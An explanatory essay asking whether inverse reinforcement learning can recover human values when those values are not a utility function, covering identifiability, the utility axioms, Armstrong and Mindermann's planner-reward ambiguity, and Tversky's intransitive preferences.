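# Can inverse reinforcement learning recover human values if those values are not a utility function?

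## What inverse reinforcement learning infers and what a utility function is

Inverse reinforcement learning (IRL) is a family of machine-learning methods that take a record of someone's behaviour and infer a reward function that would explain it. A reward function assigns a number to each situation and action, with higher numbers for better ones. In ordinary reinforcement learning, a designer writes the reward function and the machine searches for behaviour that collects as much reward as possible. Ng and Russell set out the inverse problem in *Algorithms for inverse reinforcement learning* (2000) with two uses in mind: teaching a machine a skill from an expert's demonstrations, and finding out which reward function a natural system is optimising.

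A person is one such natural system, and AI safety researchers took up IRL as a way for machines to learn what people value. The machine-learning researchers Steinhardt and Evans credit the proposal mainly to the computer scientist Stuart Russell, and a 2022 column in Quanta Magazine said that many in the field thought IRL was the most promising path. Part of the appeal is that nobody knows how to write human values down. Even small errors in a hand-written specification can lead to bad results, as the essay *What is ambitious value learning?* points out. Machine learning, by contrast, is good at using data to narrow a vast space of hypotheses, and records of human behaviour are plentiful.

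IRL assumes that a person's values have the form of a reward function, and its result doesn't show whether that assumption is true. The algorithm searches only among reward functions, so it returns one for almost any behaviour, including that of a person whose values have a different form. It is then unclear how that function relates to the person's values. The same question arises for reinforcement learning from human feedback, which trains a model on people's comparisons of its outputs. As Zhi-Xuan, Carroll and colleagues (2024) observe in *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment*, this method also assumes that a reward or utility function models human preferences well.

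### From behaviour to reward

IRL usually describes the person's surroundings as a Markov decision process. This consists of a set of states (the situations the person can be in), a set of actions, a transition function $\tau$ that gives the probability of each next state once the person has acted, and a discount rate $\gamma$ between 0 and 1. A policy $\pi$ gives the probability of each action in every state. The reward function $R$ gives a number to each step, depending on the state, the action and, in the most general version, the state that follows. It is scalar, meaning one number, and Markovian, meaning that it depends on the present step and not on how the person got there. Summing it along a whole course of events, with later rewards counting for less, gives the discounted return:

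$$G = R(s_0,a_0,s_1) + \gamma R(s_1,a_1,s_2) + \gamma^2 R(s_2,a_2,s_3) + \dots$$

With $\gamma = 0.9$, a reward of 10 that arrives two steps from now adds 8.1 to the return. $Q^*(s,a)$ is the return a person can expect from taking action $a$ in state $s$ and then acting as well as possible.

The IRL problem is then to find $R$, given the states, the actions, usually $\tau$ and $\gamma$, and either the policy or a sample of it. Solving it requires a behavioural model, which is an assumption about how a person's reward function leads to their actions. In *Partial Identifiability and Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, Skalse and Abate (2024) treat three such models as standard.

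The oldest is optimality: the person only ever takes actions with the highest $Q^*$. Under this model nobody makes mistakes, which is a lot to ask. Boltzmann rationality relaxes it by letting the probability of an action grow exponentially with its value:

$$P(a \mid s) = \frac{\exp(\beta\, Q^*(s,a))}{\sum_{a'} \exp(\beta\, Q^*(s,a'))}$$

The rationality parameter is $\beta$. When $\beta$ is zero, the person chooses at random, and as it grows without limit, their choices approach perfect ones. In the remaining model, maximum causal entropy, the person maximises expected return plus a bonus, with weight $\alpha$, for keeping their choices random. The resulting policy has the same exponential form, but the values in the exponent account for the person's later randomness. To illustrate why this model might fit people, Skalse and Abate describe a choice between a direct train and a slightly faster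 route with several changes. A perfect traveller would take the faster route, but someone who knows they sometimes miss connections may sensibly take the direct train. For a single choice with nothing after it, the two noisy models are the same, with $\beta = 1/\alpha$.

All three behavioural models are crude as psychology. Skalse and Abate also work out how wrong a model can be before it makes the inferred reward unreliable. We start with a case where the model is right.

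### Tea, coffee and water

Suppose that someone chooses between tea and coffee every morning and picks tea 73% of the time. There is one state and nothing follows from the choice, so the value of each drink is simply its utility $U$. Boltzmann rationality gives

$$\beta\,\bigl(U(\text{tea}) - U(\text{coffee})\bigr) = \ln\frac{0.73}{0.27} \approx 1.$$

So the person prefers tea, and the product of the rationality parameter and the utility gap is about 1. The data determine only this product, so a gap of 1 with $\beta = 1$ fits the record as well as a gap of 0.1 with $\beta = 10$. Observing more mornings would not show whether the person has a strong preference and chooses carelessly or has a mild preference and chooses carefully.

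The inferred utilities can still be used to make testable predictions. Suppose the same person, offered coffee or water, takes coffee 88% of the time. The product for that pair is about 2, so if $\beta$ stays the same, the gap between coffee and water is twice the gap between tea and coffee, whatever $\beta$ is. The product for tea and water must then be about 3, and the model predicts that the person will take tea over water about 95% of the time. Nobody has observed that choice yet, so if the prediction holds, it is some evidence for the inferred utilities.

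What stays unknown here does no damage. Adding 5 to all three utilities changes no gap, and so no choice. Doubling all three and halving $\beta$ changes no choice either. Choices that unfold over time leave more room, because reward can also move around within a course of events. Take any function $\Phi$ that gives a number to each state, and change the reward to

$$R'(s,a,s') = R(s,a,s') + \gamma\,\Phi(s') - \Phi(s).$$

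Reinforcement-learning researchers call this potential shaping. The person gets a bonus on entering a state and pays it back on leaving. Along any course of events the added terms cancel in pairs, until only $-\Phi(s_0)$ remains, and $s_0$, the starting point, is the same whatever the person does. Every policy's value shifts by the same amount and their ranking stays as it was. (Adding a constant to every reward is the special case in which $\Phi$ is the same everywhere.)

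Redistributing reward among an action's possible results also leaves behavior unchanged if the action's expected reward stays the same. If a café's dish of the day is soup half the time and salad the other half, a reward of 2 for soup and 0 for salad gives the same expected reward for ordering it as 0 and 2, or 1 and 1. Skalse and Abate prove that for a known $\beta$ or $\alpha$, the two noisy models leave exactly two ambiguities, shaping and this redistribution. A wrong $\beta$ or $\alpha$ only rescales the inferred reward. The optimality model leaves more ambiguity, because optimal behavior shows which actions are best but almost nothing about how the rest compare. A reward of zero everywhere makes every policy optimal. Ng and Russell called this "degeneracy" and suggested choosing, among the rewards that fit, one that distinguishes the observed policy from other policies as much as possible.

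When several reward functions fit the same behaviour equally well, the reward function is said to be partially identifiable. This is harmless only while the environment stays the same. If the diner moves to a café that lets customers pick soup or salad, the three rewards that were indistinguishable lead to three different orders. Skalse and Abate show that after any change to an environment's transition function, some reward functions that fitted the old behaviour equally well are as far apart in the new environment as the paper's distance measure allows. A change in the discount rate has the same effect, except in trivial environments.

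That already limits how well values can be learned, since the purpose of inferring them is to act in situations the person has not yet faced. But describing the problem as a limit on finding the right reward function assumes that one exists.

### When preferences amount to a utility function

In the 1940s, John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern gave the classical account of when a person's preferences can be represented by numbers. They start from a preference relation, a set of comparisons in which $A \succsim B$ means that the person likes $A$ at least as much as $B$. If $B \succsim A$ also holds, the person is indifferent between them. The options include gambles, written $pA + (1-p)C$ for getting $A$ with probability $p$ and $C$ otherwise. Four axioms constrain the comparisons.

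The completeness axiom says that for any two options, a person likes the first at least as much as the second, the second at least as much as the first, or both. It allows indifference but excludes anyone who finds two options impossible to compare. *Settling the Reward Hypothesis* (Bowling, Martin and colleagues, 2022) mentions justice and mercy as a pair that might be impossible to compare.

Transitivity requires that if $A \succsim B$ and $B \succsim C$, then $A \succsim C$. This excludes a person who prefers tea to coffee, coffee to water and water to tea.

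Continuity requires that if $A \succsim B \succsim C$, then some probability $p$ makes the person indifferent between $B$ for certain and the gamble $pA + (1-p)C$. A person who would refuse any risk of death, however small, in exchange for a better cup of tea violates this axiom, because no such $p$ exists for them.

Independence requires that $A \succsim B$ exactly when $pA + (1-p)C \succsim pB + (1-p)C$, for every $p$ strictly between 0 and 1. Someone who prefers tea to coffee must also prefer a coin flip that gives tea on heads and water on tails to the same flip with coffee in place of tea. This excludes people who weigh a gamble as a whole, for instance because they value certainty itself. Bowling and colleagues remark that many readers once found independence the implausible one of the four axioms.

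The von Neumann–Morgenstern theorem is that a person's preferences satisfy all four axioms if and only if there is a utility function $u$ such that the person always prefers the option with the higher expected $u$. The function is unique except for its zero point and unit, so $2u + 7$ represents the same preferences as $u$.

The utilities come from the break-even points. Tea, the best drink, gets 1, and water, the worst, gets 0. Coffee's utility is the probability of tea at which the person is indifferent between a certain coffee and a gamble between tea and water. This method can give different relative utilities from counting mornings. The frequencies above give tea, coffee and water utilities of 3, 2 and 0, so a two-thirds chance of tea and a one-third chance of water is worth the same as a coffee. The Boltzmann model therefore predicts that the person will take that gamble over a certain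 coffee half the time. A real person might not, because how often people waver between two drinks and what odds they would accept are separate facts about them. The model assumes that the same utilities determine both.

### From a utility function to a reward function

IRL looks for something more specific than a utility function. Bowling and colleagues worked out the difference while examining a conjecture by the computer scientist Richard Sutton that all goals and purposes amount to maximising an expected sum of scalar rewards. They treated outcomes as whole histories, sequences of everything an agent has observed and done. Given the four axioms, each history $h$ has a utility $u(h)$, and the reward for the next step $t$ is the amount by which that step raises utility, $u(h \cdot t) - u(h)$. This reward depends on the entire past, so it is not Markovian, and an agent with limited memory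 may be unable to compute it.

To get a Markovian reward they add a fifth axiom, temporal $\gamma$-indifference. Putting the same step $t$ in front of two histories must multiply the difference in utility between them by a factor $\gamma(t)$, which lies between 0 and 1. The step may shrink the difference or leave it alone. It may not reverse it. With all five axioms, and only then, the utility of a history breaks down into a reward for its first step plus the discounted utility of the rest:

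$$u(t \cdot h) = r(t) + \gamma(t)\,u(h)$$

A person can break the fifth axiom and keep the other four. Suppose someone has one drink in the morning and one in the afternoon, and wants them to be different. Tea then coffee is worth 1, coffee then tea is worth 1, and the same drink twice is worth 0. This is a utility function, but no reward that depends only on the time of day and the drink can represent it. After a morning tea, an afternoon coffee would have to bring more reward than an afternoon tea, and after a morning coffee it would have to bring less. If the person's mornings vary, they will drink tea on about half of all afternoons. An IRL algorithm that records only the time of day and the drink will infer that they don't mind which they get, and a machine that relies on this will serve the wrong afternoon drink about half the time.

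Adding the morning's drink to the state fixes the problem. Whether a Markovian reward exists therefore depends partly on how the observer describes the situation, and any failure of this sort disappears if the state records enough. It may be hard to know in advance how much the state must record, and in the worst case it must record the entire history. The same kind of failure occurs under other definitions of a goal. *On The Expressivity of Objective-Specification Formalisms in Reinforcement Learning* (2023) reports that earlier researchers found, for each definition of a task they considered, some task that no Markovian reward captures.

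### Type signatures

Adding more information to the state does not help when a person cannot rank two options, because the problem is the use of a reward function, not the state description. *Three Dogmas of Reinforcement Learning* (2024) makes this point about designing goals. A goal written as a Markovian reward must obey all five axioms, so a designer cannot use one to express a goal that contains incomparable ends.

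In programming, a function's type signature specifies the kind of input it takes and the kind of output it gives, but not which output it gives for each input. A function that takes a date and returns a day of the week has the signature "date to weekday", even if it returns Tuesday every time. We can describe values in the same way. A utility function takes an outcome and gives a number. A partial ranking takes two outcomes and gives one of four answers: the first is better, the second is better, they are equally good, or neither is better and they are not equally good. A set of rules takes a situation and a proposed action and gives "permitted" or "forbidden", but does not rank the permitted actions.

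Translating between numbers, rankings and rules loses or adds something. Numbers always yield a ranking, but a partial ranking can't be expressed in numbers. Any two numbers are either equal or one is larger, which leaves no way to record that two options are incomparable. Rules can be expressed in numbers by scoring each forbidden action $-1$ and everything else 0, but this lets violations be traded off against each other. A machine that maximises the total will then break one promise today to prevent several broken promises next week, which a person who holds the rule may not have intended.

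The input is as open a question as the output. In *Selection Theorems*, which proposes a research programme on such questions, Wentworth notes that theorists who agree on utility functions use different inputs for them. Some use the outcomes of bets, while others use states of the world or whole trajectories of states. He thinks human goals concern latent variables, which are part of a person's model of the world but which the person does not observe directly, and he writes that utility functions "don't seem quite right" as a representation of goals. Values may also have no single type. *Computational anatomy of human values* (2023), an essay drawing on neuroscience and machine learning, raises doubts about whether it is meaningful to ask what type they have. IRL fixes the type before any data are collected. Whatever behaviour is observed, its output is a function from state, action and next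 state to a number.

### Three separate complaints

Objections to IRL on these grounds tend to conflate three claims that need different evidence and different solutions. The first is that no Markovian reward function fits the person's values, the second is that no utility function fits them, and the third is that some function fits the person's behaviour but is not what they value.

The drinker who wants variety has a utility function, but no Markovian reward can represent it if the state is described poorly. Someone who cannot rank justice against mercy has no utility function. They therefore have no Markovian reward however the state is described, because the return from such a reward would be a utility function. Economists can sometimes detect the lack of a utility function from people's choices, by testing whether any utility function could have produced a given set of purchases.

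A utility function can fit a person's behavior without describing what they value, even if their preferences satisfy every axiom. Steinhardt and Evans describe a person who walks to a café without knowing that it has closed. An algorithm that assumes people know the state of the world will infer that this person likes going for walks. They also imagine someone who spends 99 days on a boring task to reach an important goal on day 100. The hypothesis that this person enjoys boring tasks predicts their actions correctly 99% of the time, and a model that is closer to the truth but has a small error may well predict them less accurately.

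A reward function can even fit behaviour exactly. In *Utility Theory for Sequential Decision Making*, Shakerinava and Ravanbakhsh (2022) give a simple construction for any policy that always takes the same action in the same state. The reward is $+1$ for the action the policy takes and $-1$ for every other, which makes the policy optimal. This reward only restates the behaviour, so it gives no guidance in states where nobody has watched the person act. A similar construction works under Boltzmann rationality for any policy that gives every action some chance. Let $Q(s,a) = \frac{1}{\beta}\ln \pi(a \mid s)$, and define the reward of each action as its $Q$ minus the discounted value of the best action available in the next state, averaged over the possible next states. Applying the Boltzmann formula to this reward gives back exactly the policy $\pi$. Skalse and Abate use the underlying fact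 in one of their proofs. A perfect fit under this model is therefore no evidence that the person has a reward function, since every such policy can be fitted this way.

This need not trouble an engineer who only wants a machine to drive as well as a good driver. Abbeel and Ng (2004), in *Apprenticeship Learning via Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, showed that a learner can come close to the expert's performance, measured by the expert's own unknown reward, even though it may never recover that reward. But learning a person's values requires recovering the reward itself. Shakerinava and Ravanbakhsh warn people who use IRL that a reward function may work poorly unless they are sure that the agent's preferences obey the axioms. Even when the preferences do obey them, distinguishing the person's real reward function from the others that fit requires knowing how the person decides. Armstrong and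 Mindermann (2018) proved that favoring simple explanations does not supply that knowledge.

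## When the person's way of deciding is unknown

Suppose a machine has unlimited computing power and complete data on how a person would act in every possible situation. The AI alignment researcher Paul Christiano called inferring what the person wants under these conditions the "easy goal inference problem", because real data and computing power are limited, and he argued that even this easy version is hard. The machine can predict everything the person does, but to help them do better it must also identify which of their actions are mistakes, and the data doesn't include that information.

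*Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents* (Armstrong and Mindermann, 2017) models a person as a pair $(p, R)$. The reward function $R$ gives every state and action a number between $-1$ and $1$. The planner $p$ is a function that takes a reward function and returns a policy, and it contains all of the person's skill, habits and biases. A pair is compatible with the observed policy $\pi$ if $p(R) = \pi$. An analyst normally assumes a planner, such as optimality, before looking at any data. Without that assumption, the machine has to infer both $p$ and $R$ from $\pi$.

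### Every reward function fits every policy

Armstrong and Mindermann's basic theorem is that for any policy $\pi$ and any reward function $R$, some planner $p$ satisfies $p(R) = \pi$. The proof is to let $p$ be the planner that returns $\pi$ for every reward function. A complete record of someone's behaviour therefore rules out no reward function, and the only planners it rules out are those that never return $\pi$.

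More observation can reduce some of the ambiguity in IRL. For example, if a person acts optimally, watching them in enough different environments narrows down the rewards that fit their behavior. More observation can't help here, because the record of the person's behavior is already complete.

Armstrong's essay *Humans can be assigned any values whatsoever* gives a small example in which several of the competing rewards sound reasonable. An agent presses button 0 again and again. If an outsider presses a button marked X, the agent switches to button 1, and pressing X again switches it back. Perhaps the agent wants to press button 0, and X overrides that desire, as coercive brain surgery might. Perhaps it wants to press button 1, and X frees it from a social obligation. Or X might change which button it enjoys pressing. We know the agent's entire algorithm, but it gives us no reason to prefer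 any of these explanations.

### Five explanations of two drinks

In a hypothetical example with two states, morning and afternoon, and two actions, an office worker drinks tea every morning and coffee every afternoon. She prefers tea at both times and orders coffee in the afternoon only because her colleagues do. Her true reward is 1 for tea and 0 for coffee. Under her planner, she chooses the better drink in the morning and copies other people in the afternoon.

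Armstrong and Mindermann show how to construct three other compatible pairs, which they call degenerate, using only her policy.

The indifferent planner returns her policy for every reward function, and the recipe pairs it with a reward of zero everywhere. Under this explanation, she acts as she does even though nothing matters to her.

The greedy planner takes whichever action has the highest immediate reward. It is paired with a reward function that gives 1 to whatever the person does and 0 to anything else, so under this explanation she wants to do exactly what she does.

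The last degenerate pair negates both parts of the greedy one. The reward is $-1$ for whatever she does, and the anti-greedy planner takes the action with the lowest reward, so she always chooses what she hates. The two minus signs cancel, leaving her behaviour the same. Negating both parts of any compatible pair, including the true one, has the same result.

| Explanation | Morning reward (tea, coffee) | Afternoon reward (tea, coffee) | Planner | What a machine maximising this reward would serve |
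|---|---|---|---|---|
| True pair | 1, 0 | 1, 0 | Better drink in the morning, colleagues' drink in the afternoon | Tea, tea |
| Indifferent | 0, 0 | 0, 0 | This policy, whatever the reward | Anything |
| Greedy | 1, 0 | 0, 1 | Highest immediate reward | Tea, coffee |
| Anti-greedy | −1, 0 | 0, −1 | Lowest immediate reward | Coffee, tea |
| True pair, negated | −1, 0 | −1, 0 | Worse drink in the morning, colleagues' drink in the afternoon | Coffee, coffee |

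All five explanations predict her behaviour perfectly. Between them they recommend every possible combination of drinks.

### How badly the machine can do

The regret of a policy is the amount by which its expected return falls short of the best possible return:

$$\mathrm{Reg}(\pi, R) = V^*_R - V^\pi_R$$

A machine that cannot rule out any reward function might at least look for a policy that is never very bad. Armstrong and Mindermann adapt a theorem by Tom Everitt and colleagues, who studied agents with a corrupted reward signal, to show how little this achieves. For every policy $\pi$,

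$$\max_{R}\, \mathrm{Reg}(\pi, R) \;\geq\; \tfrac{1}{2}\, \max_{\pi',\,R}\, \mathrm{Reg}(\pi', R).$$

Whatever the machine does, its regret under some reward function is at least half the largest regret that any policy could have under any reward function.

Some reward function has the largest gap, $M$, between its best and worst policies. Reversing the sign of every reward swaps the best and worst policies without changing the gap. A machine that falls $x$ short of the best under the original reward falls $M - x$ short under the reversed one, so it must fall at least $M/2$ short under one of the two.

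With rewards between $-1$ and $1$, a wrong drink can reduce the office worker's reward by up to 2, so a day's drinks can reduce it by up to 4. A machine that always serves the same thing risks the full loss of 4. In the worst case, a machine that tosses a coin for each drink reduces her reward by an average of 2 a day, and by the theorem, no machine can guarantee a smaller average loss.

This is a worst case, and it treats a person who hates everything she does as a serious possibility. Most people would give that explanation a very low probability, but her behaviour alone gives them no reason to. A reviewer for NeurIPS (2018), the machine-learning conference that accepted the paper, thought that the regret result added little to Everitt's and that the paper's real contribution was to show that simplicity, one obvious reason, doesn't justify the low probability.

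### Why simplicity may not help

When many hypotheses fit the same data, scientists usually favour the simpler ones, a habit known as Occam's razor. The standard formal measure of simplicity is Kolmogorov complexity, the length in bits of the shortest program that produces an object. A simplicity prior halves a hypothesis's probability for each extra bit. The degenerate pairs look contrived, so we might expect such a prior to eliminate them.

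Preferring simpler pairs doesn't rule out the three degenerate pairs, because their complexity is always within a constant of that of the simplest compatible pair. Any program that produces a compatible pair can also produce the policy with a small addition that applies the planner to the reward, so no compatible pair is much simpler than the policy. A program that produces the policy, in turn, needs only a small addition to produce each of the degenerate pairs. Armstrong and Mindermann prove this, and also that a pair and its negation have nearly the same complexity, since each turns into the other with two minus signs.

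Both proofs depend on the programming language. One could design a language in which the true pair is the string "00" and every other pair is enormously long. The results hold for "reasonable" languages, which the paper defines as those that can express the necessary operations in short programs, but how short is a matter of intuition. Even a small difference between "comparable" complexities can matter. Under a simplicity prior, a difference of 20 bits, which is tiny next to the complexity of a human being, gives odds of about a million to one. Those odds could favour either a pair or its negation, depending on whether the language makes it easier to write "maximise this reward" or "minimise this cost", which has nothing to do with the person.

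So far, the argument shows only that the degenerate pairs are nearly as simple as the simplest pair. To conclude that a simplicity prior would give them more weight, Armstrong and Mindermann also need the claim that the true pair, or any pair that people would find reasonable, is well above the minimum complexity. They call their arguments for this claim mostly qualitative and state it as a conjecture.

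One argument is that a reasonable pair contains a lot of detail about bias. In an experiment on anchoring, the last digits of people's Social Security numbers affected how much they would pay for goods. A reasonable pair has to specify how strong this effect is for each product, why it seems stronger for chocolate than for wine, and how it varies from person to person. The degenerate pairs specify none of this. A second argument is that people judge rationality differently. Americans and Indians explained the same behaviour in systematically different ways, and participants in a study of the Allais paradox, a puzzle about choices between gambles, disagreed about which answer was rational and sometimes changed their minds after hearing an argument. A particular division into planner and reward therefore contains information about whoever made it, in addition to the information in the policy.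 A third argument is that philosophers and economists have long looked for a simple way to infer preferences from behaviour and haven't found one.

The NeurIPS reviewer criticised the submitted version for assuming this extra complexity without justification, and raised the paper's score after the authors explained it.

### The comparison with physics

Daniel Kokotajlo, an AI researcher, objected that the argument proves too much. Physicists explain events in the universe by applying laws to initial conditions. We could explain the same events with laws that do nothing and initial conditions that already contain every event, or with empty initial conditions and a single law that lists what happens. These explanations are built from the events just as the degenerate pairs are built from the policy, so they too are nearly as simple as the simplest explanation. The real laws are also complicated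 and contain information about what would have happened in other circumstances, and physicists have searched for centuries without finding all of them. If Occam's razor fails for preferences for these reasons, it should also fail for physics, which few philosophers of science would accept.

He also pointed out a gap in the argument. Suppose the shortest program for someone's policy applies their true planner to their true reward. The degenerate pairs would then contain this program and be slightly longer than it, so a search through programs in order of length would reach the true pair first. The theorems allow this, and the true pair's complexity doesn't rule it out, because the policy comes from a human brain and is complex too. Armstrong and Mindermann's argument requires the true pair to be more complex than the shortest program for the policy.

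Armstrong replied that the true pair must generate two things, the policy and a long list of facts about how biased the person is in each state. He compared this to compressed files. If one file unpacks into a picture, and a second unpacks into the same picture and a large unrelated one, the second file has to be bigger. Kokotajlo answered that this assumes what is in dispute, since on his hypothesis the shortest program for the policy already contains the facts about bias. Armstrong agreed that this was possible, but he thought that if there were a simple way to get from behaviour to biases, someone would probably have found it.

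Kokotajlo seems right that the gap exists. Whether it matters depends on how people's minds work, which several commenters discussed. One noted that a degenerate pair works perfectly well for predicting behaviour and fails only when we ask what would happen if something were different. The commenter thought physics can answer such questions because the universe really runs on simple laws that stay the same when the initial conditions change, and would be astonished if a reward in people's heads drove their behaviour in a comparable way.

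Another commenter suggested using what people say about themselves. A statement like "if I was more rational, I would be exercising right now" seems to separate the speaker's wants from their mistakes. Armstrong replied that speaking is an action, and the machine would have to decide whether the statement was honest and accurate. In the formal problem, the policy already includes everything the person would ever say, and the indifferent planner outputs those sentences along with the rest of the person's behaviour.

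Kokotajlo himself suspected that Occam's razor was insufficient, for a reason that bears on whether values are a utility function. He expected a mature science of the mind to describe people with many components, and he thought the simplest description would not divide neatly into a planner and a reward. People would then argue about which components a machine should serve and which it should improve on. Armstrong called the division a stance that we choose to take towards an agent, to predict what it does or to satisfy its preferences, and he did not claim that it was natural either.

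### What a good fit is worth

As with Boltzmann rationality, a perfect fit is not evidence that someone's values are a reward function. If the planner can be anything, a compatible reward function exists even for a person who follows rules and never ranks outcomes.

The one-line proof also applies to values that are not reward functions, because it doesn't depend on $R$ being one. The indifferent planner ignores its input, so the input could be a partial ranking, a set of rules or anything else. For any kind of object we propose as a person's values, some planner turns it into exactly what the person does. Behaviour alone therefore doesn't determine what kind of object values are or what their content is.

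Restricting the planner changes this. The earlier prediction about tea and water was possible only because the Boltzmann model, with a fixed $\beta$, limited how rewards could lead to choices. If that prediction is correct, it supports the utilities and the model together, but it doesn't rule out the negated pair, which makes the same prediction.

People routinely rule out some explanations of how others decide. Nobody thinks the participants in the anchoring experiment wanted to pay prices that matched their Social Security numbers. Armstrong and Mindermann conclude that people must share assumptions about which wants are likely and what counts as roughly rational, and that they can't have learned these assumptions from observing behaviour. They call these assumptions normative, and compare the situation to David Hume's argument that no description of how things are implies how they ought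 to be. Since people only partly agree about what is rational, somebody has to choose which assumptions a machine will use. Armstrong later proposed building such assumptions into a procedure that would synthesise a utility function for a person.

Psychology might supply the restriction instead. One idea is that many apparent biases are the best a mind can do with limited computation, which would make them predictable from how much computation thinking takes. Armstrong and Mindermann doubt this approach because it seems extremely difficult in practice and because it assumes that people's goals are roughly the same as evolution's.

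### Learning the planner from data

Several groups have tried to learn how people make mistakes instead of assuming it, but each had to add something that behaviour alone could not provide.

In an early attempt, *On the Feasibility of Learning, Rather than Assuming, Human Biases*, Shah and colleagues (2019) trained a neural network to imitate a planner on examples in which the reward was known. They then searched for the reward that would make this learned planner produce a new policy. They also tried keeping the learned planner close to optimal instead of using known rewards. This excludes the anti-greedy explanation of the office worker, but does not by itself exclude the greedy one, on which everything she does is optimal. They tested only simulated demonstrators, and concluded that the approach might work but would need better neural networks for planning.

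Schwarzer, Schneider and colleagues (2025), in *Supervised Reward Inference*, accept Armstrong and Mindermann's result and train their system on many examples of behaviour, each paired with its known reward. The system then maps new behaviour straight to a reward without modelling the planner. On Shah's test, a set of small grid worlds with six kinds of biased demonstrator and a noisy version of each, it recovered nearly all of the available reward. In a simulated task where a robot arm had to pick up and place an object, the demonstrator only reached towards the goal and never touched the object. A robot trained on the inferred reward still closed 82% of the distance to the goal, compared with 90% for one trained on the true reward, while three standard imitation methods made no progress.

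The system also coped with demonstrators that consistently reached for the wrong place. Some aimed at the mirror image of the goal, much like the anti-greedy planner. The system could not have learned from the behaviour alone to reverse what it saw; it needed the known rewards. In these experiments, a simulator supplied those rewards. No such source exists for a person's values, so whoever labels the examples has to decide what the person really wanted. The method also assumes that people behave the same way in training and in use. *Learning the Preferences of a Learning Agent* (2026) points out that much of the earlier work on inferring people's errors similarly treats a person's policy as fixed over time, though people learn.

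Other researchers keep a standard model of choice but let its rationality parameter $\beta$ vary. When language models learn from human comparisons, $\beta$ is usually a single number for everybody and every question, which treats bias as if it were random noise. *Mitigating Cognitive Bias in RLHF by Altering Rationality* (2026) instead makes $\beta$ depend on the context, so answers that are probably biased count for less. The method needs some prior idea of which answers those are.

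*Jointly Modeling Preferences and Imperfect Decision-Making in Large Language Models* (Abels, Fernández Domingos and Lenaerts, 2026) infers preferences and errors together, but in language models rather than people. The researchers instructed three models on what to care about and had them play games about sharing and preserving resources. They assumed a utility function with a fixed form, which weighs an agent's own payoff, its partner's payoff, the gap between them and the effect on the environment. Five other parameters describe departures from maximising this function: imprecise choices, discounting of later outcomes, looking only one step ahead, a tendency to repeat or avoid the last action, and occasional random choices. The starting assumptions favoured utility maximisation unless the data contradicted it.

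The combined model predicted new choices better than versions that left out the errors or fixed the preferences at their instructed values. Its estimates broadly matched the instructions, with correlations of 0.87 to 0.92 in the three games. But for models instructed to care only about the environment, the average inferred weight on the environment was 0.985 in one game and 0.423 in another, where a perfect match would be 1. A small contribution to a common fund can mean that an agent doesn't care about others, that it isn't looking ahead, or that it discounts the future, and the more one explanation accounts for, the less is left for the others. Abels and colleagues acknowledge that estimating preferences and errors together doesn't establish a unique way to separate them.

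Another approach is to intervene instead of only watching. *Provenance and Authorization in Autobiographical Language Models* (2026) proves that if two possible worlds produce the same archive of someone's behaviour but call for different actions, any procedure that uses only the archive will fail at least half the time in one of them. This is true however long the archive is. Reliable statements of preference, experiments, or good reasons to exclude one of the worlds can help.

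*From Observation to Intervention* (Biechy, Li and colleagues, 2026) analyzes a case where an experiment succeeds. A diner tries restaurants and goes back to those that seem good, while an observer sees where the diner eats but not how the meals turn out. The diner remembers half of all bad meals as good, so a restaurant that is good 50% of the time seems good 75% of the time, and one that is good 20% of the time seems good 60% of the time. This diner's visits follow the same pattern as those of an unbiased diner in a town where the two restaurants really are good 75% and 60% of the time, so no amount of watching will tell the two diners apart.

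If the bias depends on what the diner already believes, the observer can expose it by arranging a run of bad meals at a favourite restaurant. An unbiased diner eventually stops going, but one with strong confirmation bias keeps going back, because the more they trust the restaurant, the more likely they are to misremember a bad meal. Biechy and colleagues prove that if the diner is confident enough at the start, the observer can tell the two types apart with as little error as they like by making the run long enough.

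This doesn't contradict Armstrong and Mindermann, whose complete record would already include how the diner reacts to bad meals. The experiment works because the observer considers only two planners, both with the same starting beliefs and the same way of choosing, and ignores the possibility that the diner enjoys bad food. Even within those limits it can fail, because a diner who forgets some of the good meals but remembers every bad one will react to the bad run just as an unbiased diner would.

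## A person whose choices run in a circle

Armstrong and Mindermann's problem arises even if everyone has a reward function. A person who prefers A to B, B to C and C to A doesn't have one, because no numbers satisfy $u(A) > u(B) > u(C) > u(A)$. An IRL algorithm will still return a reward function for this person. How much that matters depends partly on whether such people exist.

### Tversky's gambles

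An employer might care most about intelligence but not trust small differences in test scores. If two candidates' IQs differ by more than 3 points, he hires the brighter one, and otherwise he hires the more experienced one. Suppose three candidates have IQs of 118, 120 and 122, and those with lower IQs have more experience. The employer would prefer 118 to 120 and 120 to 122 because of experience, but 122 to 118 because of intelligence. In *Intransitivity of Preferences* (1969), the psychologist Amos Tversky used a rule of this kind to design an experiment in which he expected some people to choose in circles.

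Tversky designed five gambles, a to e. Gamble a gave a 7 in 24 chance of $5.00. Each later gamble raised the chance by 1 in 24 and lowered the prize by 25 cents, ending with an 11 in 24 chance of $4.00. The expected value rose from $1.46 to $1.83. Each gamble was shown on a card that gave the prize as a number but the chance only as the black part of a disc, so neighbouring gambles looked almost equally likely to pay out. Tversky expected some people to choose between neighbouring gambles by prize and to consider the difference in chance only when the gambles were far apart.

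To find such people, Tversky held a preliminary session with eighteen Harvard undergraduates and kept the eight who usually chose the bigger prize between neighbouring gambles but chose e over a. Over five weekly sessions, each of them chose between every pair of gambles 20 times, with other gambles mixed in to make earlier answers harder to remember. Tversky counted a gamble as preferred if the person chose it more than half the time. By this standard, six of the eight had circular preferences, and for five of them his statistical test rejected transitivity.

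Tversky's first subject chose a over b 75% of the time, b over c 85%, c over d 80% and d over e 85%, yet chose e over a 85% of the time. When Tversky explained transitivity to the subjects afterwards, they were almost certain that their preferences were transitive.

A second experiment, on choosing college applicants, gave similar results. About 31% of the triples were circular, against the 20% expected if preferences were transitive. Here too Tversky selected the participants, 15 out of 36, and he built the applicants' scores around each person's earlier answers. That selection is reasonable for testing whether he could produce reliable circles, but it means his results don't show how common circles are. When he widened the gaps in probability between the gambles, only 6 people in a new group of 36 met his selection criterion, compared with 13 for the original gambles.

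A person's choices can run in a circle even if they take every small difference into account. Suppose they compare two options one attribute at a time, give each difference a weight and add up the weights. Tversky proved that with three or more attributes, such preferences are transitive only if each weight is proportional to the difference in subjective value. If the person gives large differences more than their proportional weight, even on one attribute, some of the possible options will form a circle.

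### Rankings that change from day to day

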